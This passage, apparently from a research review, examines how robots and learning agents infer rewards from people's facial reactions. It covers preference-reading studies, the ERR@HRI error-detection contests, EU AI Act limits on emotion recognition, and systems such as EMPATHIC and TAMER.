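Candon and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, but warn that a robot that ignores the change could fail to respond to muted reactions later on. How the robot should adjust depends on why the reactions became muted. If the gain has fallen and people are just as pleased as before, the robot should treat a faint smile in game 6 like a broad one in game 3. If the novelty has worn off and people are less pleased, correcting for the decline would hide their loss of pleasure. The sum of action units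 cannot distinguish these possibilities, or even smiles from frowns.

Both sessions lasted an hour or less, so they may provide little evidence about a robot that someone has owned for a year. They are also consistent with the finding that expressiveness is fairly stable over months. That correlation reflects how expressive people are relative to each other, and everyone could become less expressive without changing the order.

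### Fitting a model to one person

An obvious solution to such large differences between faces is to give each user their own model. Li and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Developers can train the model only on that person's recordings, which suits a machine with few users and a long working life, such as a household robot. They can also add recordings of other people, generate artificial examples, or fine-tune a general model, which means continuing its training on the new person's data.

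Another option is to use a separate model for each group of users. Several studies in the survey found that separate classifiers for men and women recognised emotions more accurately than a general one. But the gain can only be small if gender explains as little of the variation in expressiveness as it did in the 2026 video data.

Baseline and gain are easier to adjust for because the adjustment doesn't require knowing what caused each expression. The program can record a face for a while, subtract the person's average smile from every new smile, and divide the result by how much that person's smiles usually vary. In the invented example at the start of this section, the high-baseline and low-gain observers would then look much like the typical one.

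This correction can introduce errors of its own. Subtracting a person's average expression treats their usual face as neutral, so if the robot has annoyed its owner all week, an annoyed face will count as neutral. Dividing by the person's usual variation magnifies the camera's errors along with the smiles, which is a serious problem for someone whose face hardly moves.

The correction does not establish whether a person smiles more after successes or after failures. A program can learn this from recordings of the face only if they are labelled to show which actions succeeded. How many labelled actions it needs depends on the person. For someone who smiles at 80% of successes and 20% of failures, about ten of each would usually be enough to detect the difference by ordinary statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection). For someone who smiles at 80% of successes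 and 60% of failures, it would take about 80 of each. At five labelled actions a day, collecting them would take more than a month, and the person's expressions may change again in that time.

Candon (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, points out that people's faces are neutral most of the time and that only a few frames of video may contain a reaction to the robot. She proposes that a robot should predict how someone will react and ask for explicit feedback when the reaction differs greatly from its prediction. For example, if the robot expected a cook to smile when it fetched an ingredient, but the cook kept glancing at the recipe, it would ask whether it had brought the right thing. Each answer would also give it a labelled example of that person's expressions. But if the robot had learned from other people to expect smiles and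 treat them as a sign of success, someone who always smiles at failures might never trigger a question, so it would also need to ask about some of the smiles it was confident about.

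## What people and programs can read from a face

Even when a face responds clearly to an event, the person or program reading it can make mistakes. To measure those mistakes, an experimenter has to know the right answer in advance, which is difficult if the reader is judging what someone felt.

### Guessing which picture someone preferred

In *Inferring the preferences of others from spontaneous, low-emotional facial expressions*, North, Todorov and Osherson (2010) secretly filmed eight people looking at pairs of pictures, one picture at a time. Each person chose only after both pictures had disappeared, picking the more attractive of two people, the funnier of two cartoons, the cuter of two animals or the better of two paintings. These choices served as the right answers when another 56 people watched the faces, without seeing the pictures, and guessed which picture each person had chosen.

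A learning agent has much the same task. It must infer which of two outcomes someone prefers when the person isn't trying to tell it. *Automated Prediction of Preferences Using Facial Expressions* (Masip, North and colleagues, 2014) reports the viewers' results. Each pair had two pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pictures | Length of each clip | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
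| People | 3 seconds | 54.7% |
| Cartoons | 7 seconds | 67.6% |
| Paintings | 3 seconds | 56.1% |
| Animals | 3 seconds | 54.8% |

On average, the viewers judged about 58% of the pairs correctly. They did best with cartoons, perhaps because amusement shows on the face more than admiration for a painting does. But the cartoon clips were also more than twice as long, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

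The viewers also rated how expressive each person was, and these ratings did not predict whose preferences they could read. This agrees with the later study of video calls, in which raters found expressive people easier to read but did not judge them more accurately. The earlier result is weak evidence by itself, though, because with only eight people on film, a correlation would have had to be about .7 to reach statistical significance.

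A second experiment, in *Accuracy of Inferring Self- and Other-Preferences from Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (North, Todorov and Osherson, 2012), used ratings from −10 to 10 instead of a choice between two pictures. The researchers secretly filmed 28 students rating 72 pictures. At least a month later, 26 of the students returned and guessed the ratings from three-second clips of themselves and three other students.

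For other people's faces, the average correlation between the guesses and the true ratings was .14. It was highest for pictures of animals (.21) and not statistically different from zero for pictures of people (.06). North and colleagues use a standard conversion to translate the .14 into 57% accuracy. If ratings and guesses follow bell curves, someone with this skill would correctly pick which of two pictures a person liked more only about 54% of the time.

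The students were not reliably better at reading their own faces (.19). The clips may have contained little information, or people may not know what they look like when mildly pleased because they rarely see their own expressions. Showing the clips to close friends, who have had years of practice reading the same face, would help decide between these explanations.

Both experiments showed mild pictures to people who were alone, so they probably underestimate how much a person's face reveals after they see their robot break something. The results apply better to reactions to the small successes and failures that make up most of a household robot's work.

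### A program that measured movement

Masip and colleagues tried to automate the same guesses. Their software placed 66 points on the face in each frame and calculated the average distance of the points from their centre. It then measured how much this distance varied during the clip. The program picked the clip in each pair in which the face had moved more.

The researchers excluded clips in which something hid part of the face, as well as a participant who chewed gum throughout. On the remaining 235 pairs, two versions of the measure were right 58.3% and 58.7% of the time, about the same as the human viewers.

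These results depend on reversing the rule for two categories. Masip and colleagues noticed that viewers' faces moved more when they looked at unattractive people and at animals that were not cute, so for those categories they picked the face that had moved less. They made this decision after looking at the same clips they used for the test, so the reported accuracy is optimistic. Without the reversal, the two measures would have been right for about 51% and 50% of the pairs.

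More facial movement went with liking a cartoon but with disliking a face, so the amount of movement had no fixed meaning. This reversal matters more to a learning agent than the 58% does, because the agent would have to learn what the amount of movement meant separately for each kind of event.

A support vector machine that could give each of the 66 points its own weight did no better overall. It was right about 58% of the time, and for animals it did worse than guessing (45.8%).

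Masip and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the viewers' accuracy and the programs' scores, and take this as a sign that people and programs disagreed. The calculation they describe doesn't support that. It correlates how often viewers were right about a pair with how much more the first face moved than the second. Because the preferred picture could come first or second, this correlation would be close to zero even if viewers had relied only on movement.

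### How recognition programs are trained and scored

Most programs that read faces work in two steps. Software such as OpenFace first finds the face in each frame of video and estimates which action units are active and how strongly. A second program, the classifier, turns those measurements into a label such as "happy" or "error". Developers train the classifier on many labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. They then test it on examples it has not seen. Some newer programs skip the first step and learn directly from the pixels.

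A score on such a test measures agreement with the labels, so its meaning depends on where the labels came from. Often they are the opinions of annotators who looked at the face. Suppose annotators' labels match what people felt in 60% of clips, and a program agrees with the annotators in 90%. If there are only two possible labels, and the program's disagreements have nothing to do with whether the annotators were right, the program is right about the feeling in only 58% of clips (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), even though its developers could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 90%.

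A program trained to agree with human judges also learns their mistakes. The people who judged the frustrated students' smiles mistook almost half of them for delight, and a program trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

Other labels come from the person on film, as in the preference experiments, or from the event, such as whether the robot failed. These are harder to collect but much closer to what an agent needs. The type of expression matters too. Masip and colleagues complain that most public collections of faces contain posed, exaggerated expressions, and the acted frustration described earlier shows how misleading these can be.

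Scores can also be inflated when clips of the same person appear in both the training set and the test set, as may have happened with the frustrated smiles. Careful developers therefore test on people who are absent from the training data. That is the right test for a household robot's first day in a new home, though it may underestimate how well the robot could do after learning its owner's quirks.

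### Contests to detect a robot's mistakes

Since 2024, researchers have run three contests, called ERR@HRI, to test whether programs can detect a robot's errors from people's reactions. The organisers released labelled measurements taken from recordings for the first two contests, and the videos themselves for the third. Each time, they provided a simple program as a baseline and scored all entries on data from people who were not in the training data.

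In such contests, plain accuracy is a poor measure because errors are rare. If a robot errs 10% of the time, a program that always answers "no error" is right 90% of the time and is useless. The organisers therefore relied partly on a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of errors that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

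F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. *Macro F1* is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding errors and one for finding the moments without errors.

*ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest. It used nearly 12 hours of recordings in which a robot coach led 23 employees through positive-psychology exercises at their workplace. Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the employee seemed awkward although the robot had done nothing wrong. The baseline programs received measurements of the face, voice and posture. In the table below, the figures for always answering "no" are calculated from the share of the test recordings that each label covers.

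| What the program had to detect | Share of test time | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Baseline macro F1 | Macro F1 of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mistake | 17% | 71% | 83% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| User awkwardness | 23% | 73% | 77% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Either of the two | 34% | 68% | 66% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The baselines were less accurate at detecting robot mistakes and awkwardness than a program that never flagged anything, but they had a better macro F1. Spitale and colleagues describe the results as slightly above chance, which seems fair. Three teams submitted their own programs.

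One entrant, Janssens (2024), objected that macro F1 scores programs too highly when they nearly always give the more common answer. The last row of the table supports this objection, since a program that never detects anything still scores 0.40 out of 1. Janssens also calculated F1 for the problem moments alone, where such a program scores zero.

Pramanick and Rossi (2024) point out that a robot can directly observe some breakdowns, such as its own failure to answer someone, but must analyse the person's behaviour to detect subtler ones. Reading the person's face would give the robot new information only in the subtler cases.

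#### Errors in conversation

The second contest, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), used 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both powered by large language models. People planned a day trip to Edinburgh, for instance, or chose equipment for surviving in a desert. Annotators labelled two kinds of error: departures from how the designers meant the robot to behave, and moments when the user interrupted to correct the robot, which the contest treated as errors from the user's point of view.

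The scoring imitated live use, in which a program has to raise an alarm while the conversation is going on. From the published percentages and scores, it is possible to work out what the baseline did on the test recordings, which came from five people:

| Type of error | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the robot's design | 34 of 86 | 163 | 0.24 |
| User interrupts to correct the robot | 9 of 31 | 97 | 0.13 |

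Cao and colleagues also give the second F1 as 0.29, but the F1 calculated from the counts is 0.13, and 0.29 appears to be the share of errors caught. Even these scores are slightly too high, because the organisers adjusted the program's threshold after seeing its results on the test recordings. Two teams entered and beat the baseline.

False alarms are the main problem for a learning agent. More than 80% of the alarms for the first kind of error were false, and more than 90% for the second. A robot that lowered its reward estimate at every alarm would mostly penalise actions that were fine. The same program was right about 97% of short stretches of conversation in the second task, but about 97% of the stretches contained no such error, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate.

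The results also don't show how much the face alone contributed. The program had the sound of the user's voice and a numerical summary of the words, so it may have caught some errors from what people said. The labels for the second kind of error would also miss cases where someone noticed a mistake but politely let it pass.

#### Faces alone

The third contest, held in Naples in October 2026, comes closest to testing what can be read from the face alone. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, gave the teams webcam videos of people watching short films at home. The webcam videos came without sound or text.

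In the first task, a program had to decide from a viewer's face whether the film they were watching showed a failure. The 45 viewers had each watched up to 46 films, of which 40 showed a robot or a person failing at something and six showed no failure. The baseline program's macro F1 was 0.502 on nine people it had not been trained on. A program that guessed "failure" at random for 87% of the clips, the true share, would score almost exactly the same.

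The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of film. The baseline scored 0.892 for failures but only 0.113 for films without one. The reported scores fit only one set of counts:

| | Program answered "failure" | Program answered "no failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film showed a failure | 259 | 24 | 283 |
| Film showed no failure | 39 | 4 | 43 |

When the program answered "no failure", it was right 4 times out of 28, or 14%. Films without a failure made up 13% of the clips, so the answer provided almost no information.

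The contest also measured how soon a program first gave the correct answer. For failure films, the baseline did so after 8.8% of the clip on average, or less than a second and a half into a clip of average length. That speed alone doesn't show that the baseline can recognize failure, because a program that always answered "failure" would be even faster.

In the second task, which tested anticipation, twenty-nine people watched films that stopped before the outcome and said whether they expected a good or bad ending. The program had to infer each viewer's answer from about two seconds of video of their face. The organisers scored this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the program gives a higher score for "bad ending" to a random clip of a viewer who expected one than to a random clip of a viewer who expected a good ending. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program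 scores 1.

The baseline's AUC was 0.564 on 180 test clips. A program that guessed would do at least this well about 7% of the time even if the clips were independent, which they were not, because they came from only six people.

Answers in this task were scored against what the viewer expected, regardless of what happened next in the film. A robot that did the task perfectly could therefore detect when its owner expected trouble. That could be very useful while the robot is still holding the cup, but an owner can worry needlessly. An agent that treated expected trouble as a bad outcome would learn to avoid anything that made people nervous.

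Three teams submitted valid programs, and each beat the baseline in at least one task. Parreira and colleagues do not give the teams' scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

These faces may have contained information that the baselines missed. The baselines were fairly standard image-recognition networks, and the network for the first task processed only five frames per second, so it could miss a quick wince. It also had few examples of people watching an uneventful film. The viewers had no stake in what they saw, unlike the people who reacted visibly when the robot arm beside them dropped a box.

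A higher score would also need careful interpretation, because the organisers tested programs on new people but drew the films from the same set used in training. With only six uneventful films, a program could do well by learning how people look while watching those six, and then fail on a seventh.

#### Finding the moment of failure

*REPAIR-Bench*, a benchmark from June 2026, sets a task closer to what a working robot needs. A program tracks the user's face, head and gaze and has to find the moment when the robot could detect that its spoken answer had failed. The benchmark places this moment at the end of the answer, since the first few words of a bad answer may be sensible.

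Some of the programs tested performed competitively when they also received statistics from earlier exchanges, such as how many answers had already failed. But these statistics relied on the true labels for those exchanges, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have.

### Reading the scene as well as the face

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can use the scene around a face. This should help, because many ambiguous expressions become clear once the viewer knows what happened. It also makes it harder to tell what the face contributed to the model's answer. Given an image of a smiling owner and a broken cup, a model may correctly infer that things went badly, but it could have inferred this from the cup alone.

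A fair test would give the same model the face alone, the scene alone, and both together, much as the tennis experiment did with faces and bodies. The face adds information only if the model does better with both than with the scene alone. For a learning agent, this comparison matters more than the model's overall accuracy, because an agent that could already judge outcomes from the scene would have little need to watch faces.

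Two general tests of these models from 2025, HRIBench and the Human-Robot Social Interaction dataset, cover how well models perceive people and reason about social situations, but Parreira and colleagues note that neither is mainly about detecting errors. A model can describe an expression plausibly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the outcome, as when the delivery robot complimented a woman on her laugh after stopping too far from her.

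### Emotion recognition under European law

One response to this uncertainty is to stop trying to name the emotion. In *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) advise roboticists to look for correlations between people's reactions and a robot's failures rather than for meaning in the reactions themselves.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, detecting a smile or frown counts as emotion recognition only when a system uses it to infer an emotion or intention. Another recital cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their main shortcomings. These shortcomings correspond closely to the first three tests that Barrett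 and colleagues proposed for treating a smile as an expression of happiness.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as images of their faces, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems take effect later than the ban. It also requires those who use emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them.

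How the law would treat an agent that learns from faces without naming any emotion is less clear. The recitals list satisfaction as an emotion, and estimating from someone's face how good an outcome was for them looks a lot like estimating their satisfaction. If a court treated the two as the same, a household robot could still learn from its owner's smiles, but a warehouse robot could not learn the same way from the people working beside it.

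## Agents that have learned from facial reactions

A program that reads a face correctly still has to turn the reading into a reward and decide which of the agent's actions it applies to. Several research groups have built agents that attempt this, but in most cases either people made expressions on purpose to teach the agent, or the programmers decided beforehand that a smile was good. The most thorough attempt to avoid both shortcuts is EMPATHIC, which Cui and colleagues trained on the facial reactions of people watching a simulated taxi.

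### Agents taught with deliberate expressions

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, trained an agent to choose the right grip for each object, a task modelled on the control of a prosthetic arm. They worked with one well-trained user and asked them to be as expressive as possible. The user also pressed a button whenever the agent did something wrong, which gave it a reward of −5. The agent tracked 23 points on the user's brows and mouth and learned from the button presses how much future reward to expect from each arrangement of those points.

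The hardest test introduced a new object in each of 15 rounds. The user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times while training the agent with a camera and 623.6 times while training one without. But the agent without a camera received only an arbitrary label for each object, so it couldn't apply what it learned about one object to the next. In simpler tasks with two grips, the agent without a camera did better.

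The agent with the camera had no information about the object or the grip. It learned to keep changing grips until the user looked pleased, and then to move forward. This saved the user many button presses, but the agent never learned which grip suited which object, so it would need to watch the user's face during every grasp.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger study at a science museum in Amsterdam. The researchers recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 and kept the data from 498. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train a character in a Super Mario game by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers told about half of the visitors that their facial expressions would also train the character, although only the key presses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their character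 with those of their friends or family.

Afterwards, Li and colleagues used a neural network to predict which key the visitor had pressed. Its input was video of the visitor's face from one second before the key press to one second after. They tested it on visitors who were not in its training data, and random guesses would have been right about half the time.

| Instructions to visitors | Accuracy without a leaderboard | Accuracy with a leaderboard |
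|---|---|---|
| Use the keys | 66% | 73% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions | 70% | 78% |

The leaderboard improved accuracy more than the request for facial expressions did. It also made visitors' faces move more. Perhaps visitors cared more about each result when they were competing. If so, an agent could learn more from people with a stake in its success.

The 66% figure is the most relevant to implicit feedback, because nobody had asked these visitors to make faces. But they were still teaching on purpose with the keys, and the network was predicting the feedback they meant to give the character, which can differ from how well the character was playing.

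Li and colleagues tested whether the faces could have trained the character by replaying the recordings with each key press replaced by the network's guess. In three of the four groups, the resulting agents scored only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the request for expressions, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the keys people actually pressed, in a game where finishing a single level was worth 100.

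Even this result depended on the keyboard, because the simulation used facial expressions only at moments when the visitor had pressed a key. Without key presses, an agent would also have to work out which moments of the video showed a reaction to its behaviour.

The car robot in *DQN-TAMER* instead used fixed values, counting a happy face as +1 and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1. According to Li and colleagues, Joost Broekens had used fixed values as early as 2007, with nine stickers on the trainer's face to help the software. Fixed values require no labelled examples from the user, but they build in the assumption that a smile means approval.

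The robot learned to find its way through a maze even though the software turned about 15% of the readings into the opposite reward. But its learning method also used a reward from the maze itself and gradually reduced the influence of the human feedback, by half about every 6,900 steps. The demonstration didn't compare the robot with one that ignored faces, so we can't tell how much the faces helped. The 15% also covers only the software's mistakes, not real smiles at wrong turns.

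### Learning from people who were not teaching

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's facial reactions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other things as a series of pen strokes. They first ran a pilot study to find which expressions went with liking a drawing. Seven people rated 30 sketches in total while software measured their expressions. Higher ratings went with more contentment (a correlation of .58) and amusement (.55), and with less concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41). With so little data, the true correlation for contentment could be anywhere from about .28 to .78.

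In this study, the frown that the software labeled "concentration" was a sign of dislike. People may have frowned because they had to look harder at a bad drawing to work out what it was. The same frown would mean something different in a chess lesson, which is a good reason to run a pilot study for each new task.

The researchers then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches, adjusted for each person's average expression, and trained the network to produce drawings that should cause more smiles and fewer frowns. People preferred the new drawings to the old ones in 62% of blind comparisons (2,843 to 1,770). This is some of the best evidence that an agent can improve by learning from faces, because the final test measured people's stated preferences instead of their smiles.

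The new cats had larger, smiling faces, so some people may have been smiling back at them. People also smiled at the idea of a computer that draws and at their own faces on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. The network could still improve if these smiles were about as common for bad sketches as for good ones.

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, recorded five people as they drove a car through a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each, with no instruction except to explore. A neural network learned to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to be smiling. A self-driving program, which had learned to imitate a human driver, then favoured directions in which the network predicted more smiling.

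With the predicted smiles, the car drove for 80 seconds on average before a collision, compared with 53 seconds without them. It covered 1,059 square metres per run instead of 727. It explored slightly more slowly (13.3 square metres per second against 13.8), so the larger area came from crashing less often.

Zadok and colleagues treated every predicted smile as positive and did not investigate why the drivers smiled. If the drivers smiled more on open stretches, the program may only have learned to steer away from walls, a rule a programmer could have written directly. The program learned from people's reactions to their own driving, since nobody watched the self-driving car to give feedback on its mistakes.

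The systems differ in what people were trying to do and in how a smile acquired its value:

| System | Did researchers ask people to teach with their faces? | What determined the value of a smile? | Did faces train the agent live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeriah and colleagues | Yes | The user's button presses | Yes |
| *DQN-TAMER* | Yes, according to Cui and colleagues | The programmers | Yes, in a demonstration |
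| Jaques and colleagues | No | Ratings in a pilot study | No |
| Zadok and colleagues | No | The programmers | No |
| Li and colleagues | In two of four groups | Visitors' key presses | No |
| Cui and colleagues | No | Known rewards in a training task | Yes, in ten sessions |

Cui and colleagues criticise four of the earlier systems for assuming that a smile is always positive feedback. The criticism fits *DQN-TAMER* and the system by Zadok and colleagues, but not those by Veeriah and colleagues or Li and colleagues, which used button or key presses to learn what each expression meant.

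### Which event a reaction refers to

People need time to react, and by then a fast agent has moved on to something else. A common solution comes from TAMER, a method by Brad Knox and Peter Stone in which an agent learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the action likely to get the best response. TAMER divides each piece of feedback among recent actions according to how likely each one is to have caused it:

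credit for an action = ∫ f(x) dx

Here f(x) describes how likely each delay is, and the integral covers the delays that would connect the feedback to that action. Suppose 30% of reactions concern the current action, 60% the one before it, and 10% the one before that. A smile worth +1 then gives the three actions credit of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively.

*DQN-TAMER* tested the effect of delay with those same percentages and a simulated observer that approved of every step towards a goal. Adding the feedback to the agent's other rewards sped up learning when the feedback arrived immediately, but not when it was delayed. An agent that allowed for delay still learned faster than the others, even though it wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely. A rough estimate of the delay may therefore be good enough.

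Facial reactions are hard to match to specific actions because people also react to what they see coming. In the taxi recordings, Cui and colleagues found that reactions were likely to begin from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Lowered brows and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event. TAMER assigns credit only to past actions, so if an observer winced just before a crash, it would attribute the wince to the wrong action.

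The design of the task let some earlier systems avoid the problem. Jaques and colleagues showed people one sketch at a time and averaged each person's expression while the sketch was on the screen. Veeriah and colleagues' agent could wait for the user to react before moving on. A robot vacuum could also pause after each action, but its owner would soon get tired of waiting for it to finish.

### The formal problem

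Cui and colleagues call the general task learning from implicit human feedback. They define it by eight things:

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible situations, including the observer's state of mind as well as the state of the task.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another.
- Rᴴ is the observer's hidden reward function.
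- Xᴴ is the set of possible observations of the person, such as frames of video.
- Ξ gives the probability of each observation, depending on what has happened and on Rᴴ.
- d₀ gives the probability of each starting situation.
- γ is the discount factor.

The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards under the person's reward function, Rᴴ. This resembles a partially observable decision problem, in which an agent has to act without full information about its situation. Here, the missing information is what the person wants.

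The hardest part is specifying Ξ, the link between reward and reaction. An agent that knew Ξ could use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to infer the reward from a person's face. But nobody can write down Ξ in full, because it would have to account for the audience, the person's usual expressiveness, and whether they tend to smile when frustrated.

EMPATHIC gets around this by learning from examples in two stages. In the first, people watch an agent do a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a program learns a reaction mapping, a function that estimates reward from recorded reactions. In the second, an agent uses the mapping to learn a task whose rewards it doesn't know.

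The mapping receives no information about what the agent is doing, so it can be used for another task. However, it also gives the same output for a smile after a crash as for an identical smile after a success.

### Seventeen observers and a bad taxi

For the first stage, Cui and colleagues recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 per episode to lease a taxi that drove around an eight-by-eight grid. They earned $6 when the taxi picked up a passenger, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. The researchers said they were recording reactions for research, but did not ask anyone to teach the taxi.

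The researchers also tried to make the observers care about the result. Observers practised driving the taxi themselves and then chose a vehicle for each episode. They did not know that the choice affected only the vehicle's appearance.

The taxi was designed to drive badly. It chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and chose again each time it reached something. It also had a 10% chance of choosing again at every step, because the researchers hoped that sudden changes of target would provoke more reactions.

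Before training a program, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from every observer, with the objects disguised as coloured squares, and used the observer's reactions to rank the three objects by reward. The researchers scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing, and −1 for a reversed ranking.

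The six averaged 0.209, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.078). With three objects to rank, this means they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order. The best reader scored 0.569, or 78% of the pairs, and the worst scored −0.176. The best result remained significant after correcting for the six people tested. The faces therefore contained information about reward, but most of the researchers recovered little of it.

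Two people then marked smiles, pouts, raised brows, lowered brows, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls in the recordings. Nods tended to accompany good events, and lowered brows bad ones. Smiles were frequent but didn't correlate strongly with either. The pattern of reactions also looked very similar for losing $1 and losing $5. An agent could therefore learn more from these reactions about whether an event was good or bad than about how bad it was.

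### From video to a ranking of rewards

OpenFace measured the observer's head position and action units in each frame of video, 30 times a second. The program subtracted a running average from the head position so that nods and shakes would stand out from the observer's usual posture. It also calculated how quickly the head was moving back and forth. Finally, it merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement.

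For each event, a neural network received 13 merged frames, starting at the event, and estimated the probabilities that the reward was +6, −1 or −5. During training, it also had to identify the smiles, nods and other gestures that people had marked, and it received an extra penalty for mistaking a good event for a bad one or the reverse.

The researchers allowed the window to start before the event, but the best window they found did not. Although observers sometimes reacted early, including those moments did not improve the network's predictions. The head-movement measurements did use some frames from before the event.

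A single reaction is weak evidence, so Cui and colleagues combined many of them. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and the agent keeps a probability for each. After an event, it updates them with

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

where m is one of the six rankings, q is the event and x is the reaction. P(m) is the ranking's probability before the event.

Suppose, to invent an example, that the taxi hits a parked car and the observer grimaces. From the grimace, the network gives a 50% probability to a reward of −5, 30% to −1, and 20% to +6. Each of the six rankings starts with a probability of about 17%. The agent multiplies each ranking's probability by the probability the network gave to the reward which that ranking assigns to parked cars, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

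| Reward for hitting a parked car | Rankings that assign it | Probability of each after one grimace | Probability of each after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 | 25% | 33% |
| −1 | 2 | 15% | 12% |
| +6 | 2 | 10% | 5% |

After two similar grimaces, the agent assigns a probability of about 66% to parked cars being the worst objects. It still needs reactions to the other objects to choose between the two leading rankings. It then plans its route as if the most probable ranking were correct.

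Consistent errors don't average out here either. If an observer always laughs at crashes and the network classifies laughter as positive, every crash makes the agent more confident that crashing is good. An agent could avoid this only by also estimating how often that observer laughs at failures.

The method also makes it easier to connect a reaction to its cause, because the time at which the taxi reaches an object is known and only three kinds of object matter. The network therefore has to identify which of three rewards the observer has just received, but it doesn't have to determine whether the observer is reacting to the taxi at all.

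### How well EMPATHIC worked

Cui and colleagues set aside one of each observer's three episodes for the final test. Across the 17 observers, the rankings the system inferred from these episodes were significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024). They were also better than guessing when the network was trained without the gestures people had marked, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207).

The network had already trained on other episodes from the same people, so the test is more like a robot reading its owner's face than a stranger's. The system also tended to fail on observers whom the researchers had found hard to read, perhaps because their faces revealed little.

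The researchers tested the system on new people in ten live sessions, in which the taxi changed its behaviour in response to the observer's face. They held these sessions informally at home with friends because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The observers received no money and had no practice drive, so they had less reason to care about the taxi and may have understood the task less well.

In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi ended with more reward than a randomly driving taxi would be expected to get. In seven, the most probable ranking at the end would lead to the best behaviour. If only the two rankings that put passengers first count as successes, choosing rankings at random would succeed in at least seven of the ten sessions about 2% of the time.

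However, the taxi's beliefs settled firmly on those two rankings in only three of the ten sessions. In the others, they may have favored the right rankings only weakly. That would be acceptable for a simulated taxi, but a kitchen robot would need more certainty before handling a hot pan.

Fourteen of the original observers also watched a robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can the robot put in the bin and lost $1 for anything else it put there. Here the system only judged how positive each reaction was, and it averaged this score over the robot's whole movement, since observers might react at any point. The researchers averaged the scores across observers and used them to rank eight movements. The ranking agreed fairly well with the money earned (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034).

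This is the best evidence that a reaction mapping can transfer from one task to another. But about 12 people watched each movement, and averaging their reactions cancels out many individual quirks. Most household robots would have only one or two people to learn from. The observers were also the same people who had watched the taxi, so the experiment didn't test whether the mapping works for new people.

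The researchers had no success using the network to predict anything other than immediate reward. They tried having it predict whether each move was the best one available, how much reward the move would eventually lead to, and how surprising it was, but none of these versions did better on new data than always guessing the average.

Cui and colleagues suspect that the video was too similar from one step to the next. If the taxi makes a good turn and then a bad one within a second, the network receives almost the same stretch of video with two different labels. The successful version avoided this because passengers, roadblocks and cars were usually several steps apart.

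This failure limits how an agent can use the system. The taxi already knew how its moves worked, so it could learn that parked cars were bad and plan a route around them. A robot that didn't know which movements would spill the coffee could learn from the observer's face that spilling it was bad, but not how to avoid spilling it.

All 17 observers also sat alone with nothing to do but watch. At home, people look at their phones, talk to each other and think about work, so an agent would first have to decide whether a smile was a reaction to something it had done.

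### Choosing between two game partners

Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, studied people who were busy with their own task. They recruited 360 people to play Space Invaders online with a computer-controlled partner and kept the data from 194. Each person played one game with a partner that came over to help early and another with a partner that helped only after clearing its own side of the screen. Afterwards, 60% preferred the late helper, 26% preferred the early one, and 14% had no preference.

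The researchers tried to predict these preferences from answers to a questionnaire, then added measurements of the player's face, head and gaze. They scored the predictions with macro F1, averaged over the three possible answers. Random guesses that matched the true proportions of those answers scored 0.33.

| Type of program | Questionnaire only | Questionnaire and nonverbal signals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
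| K-nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
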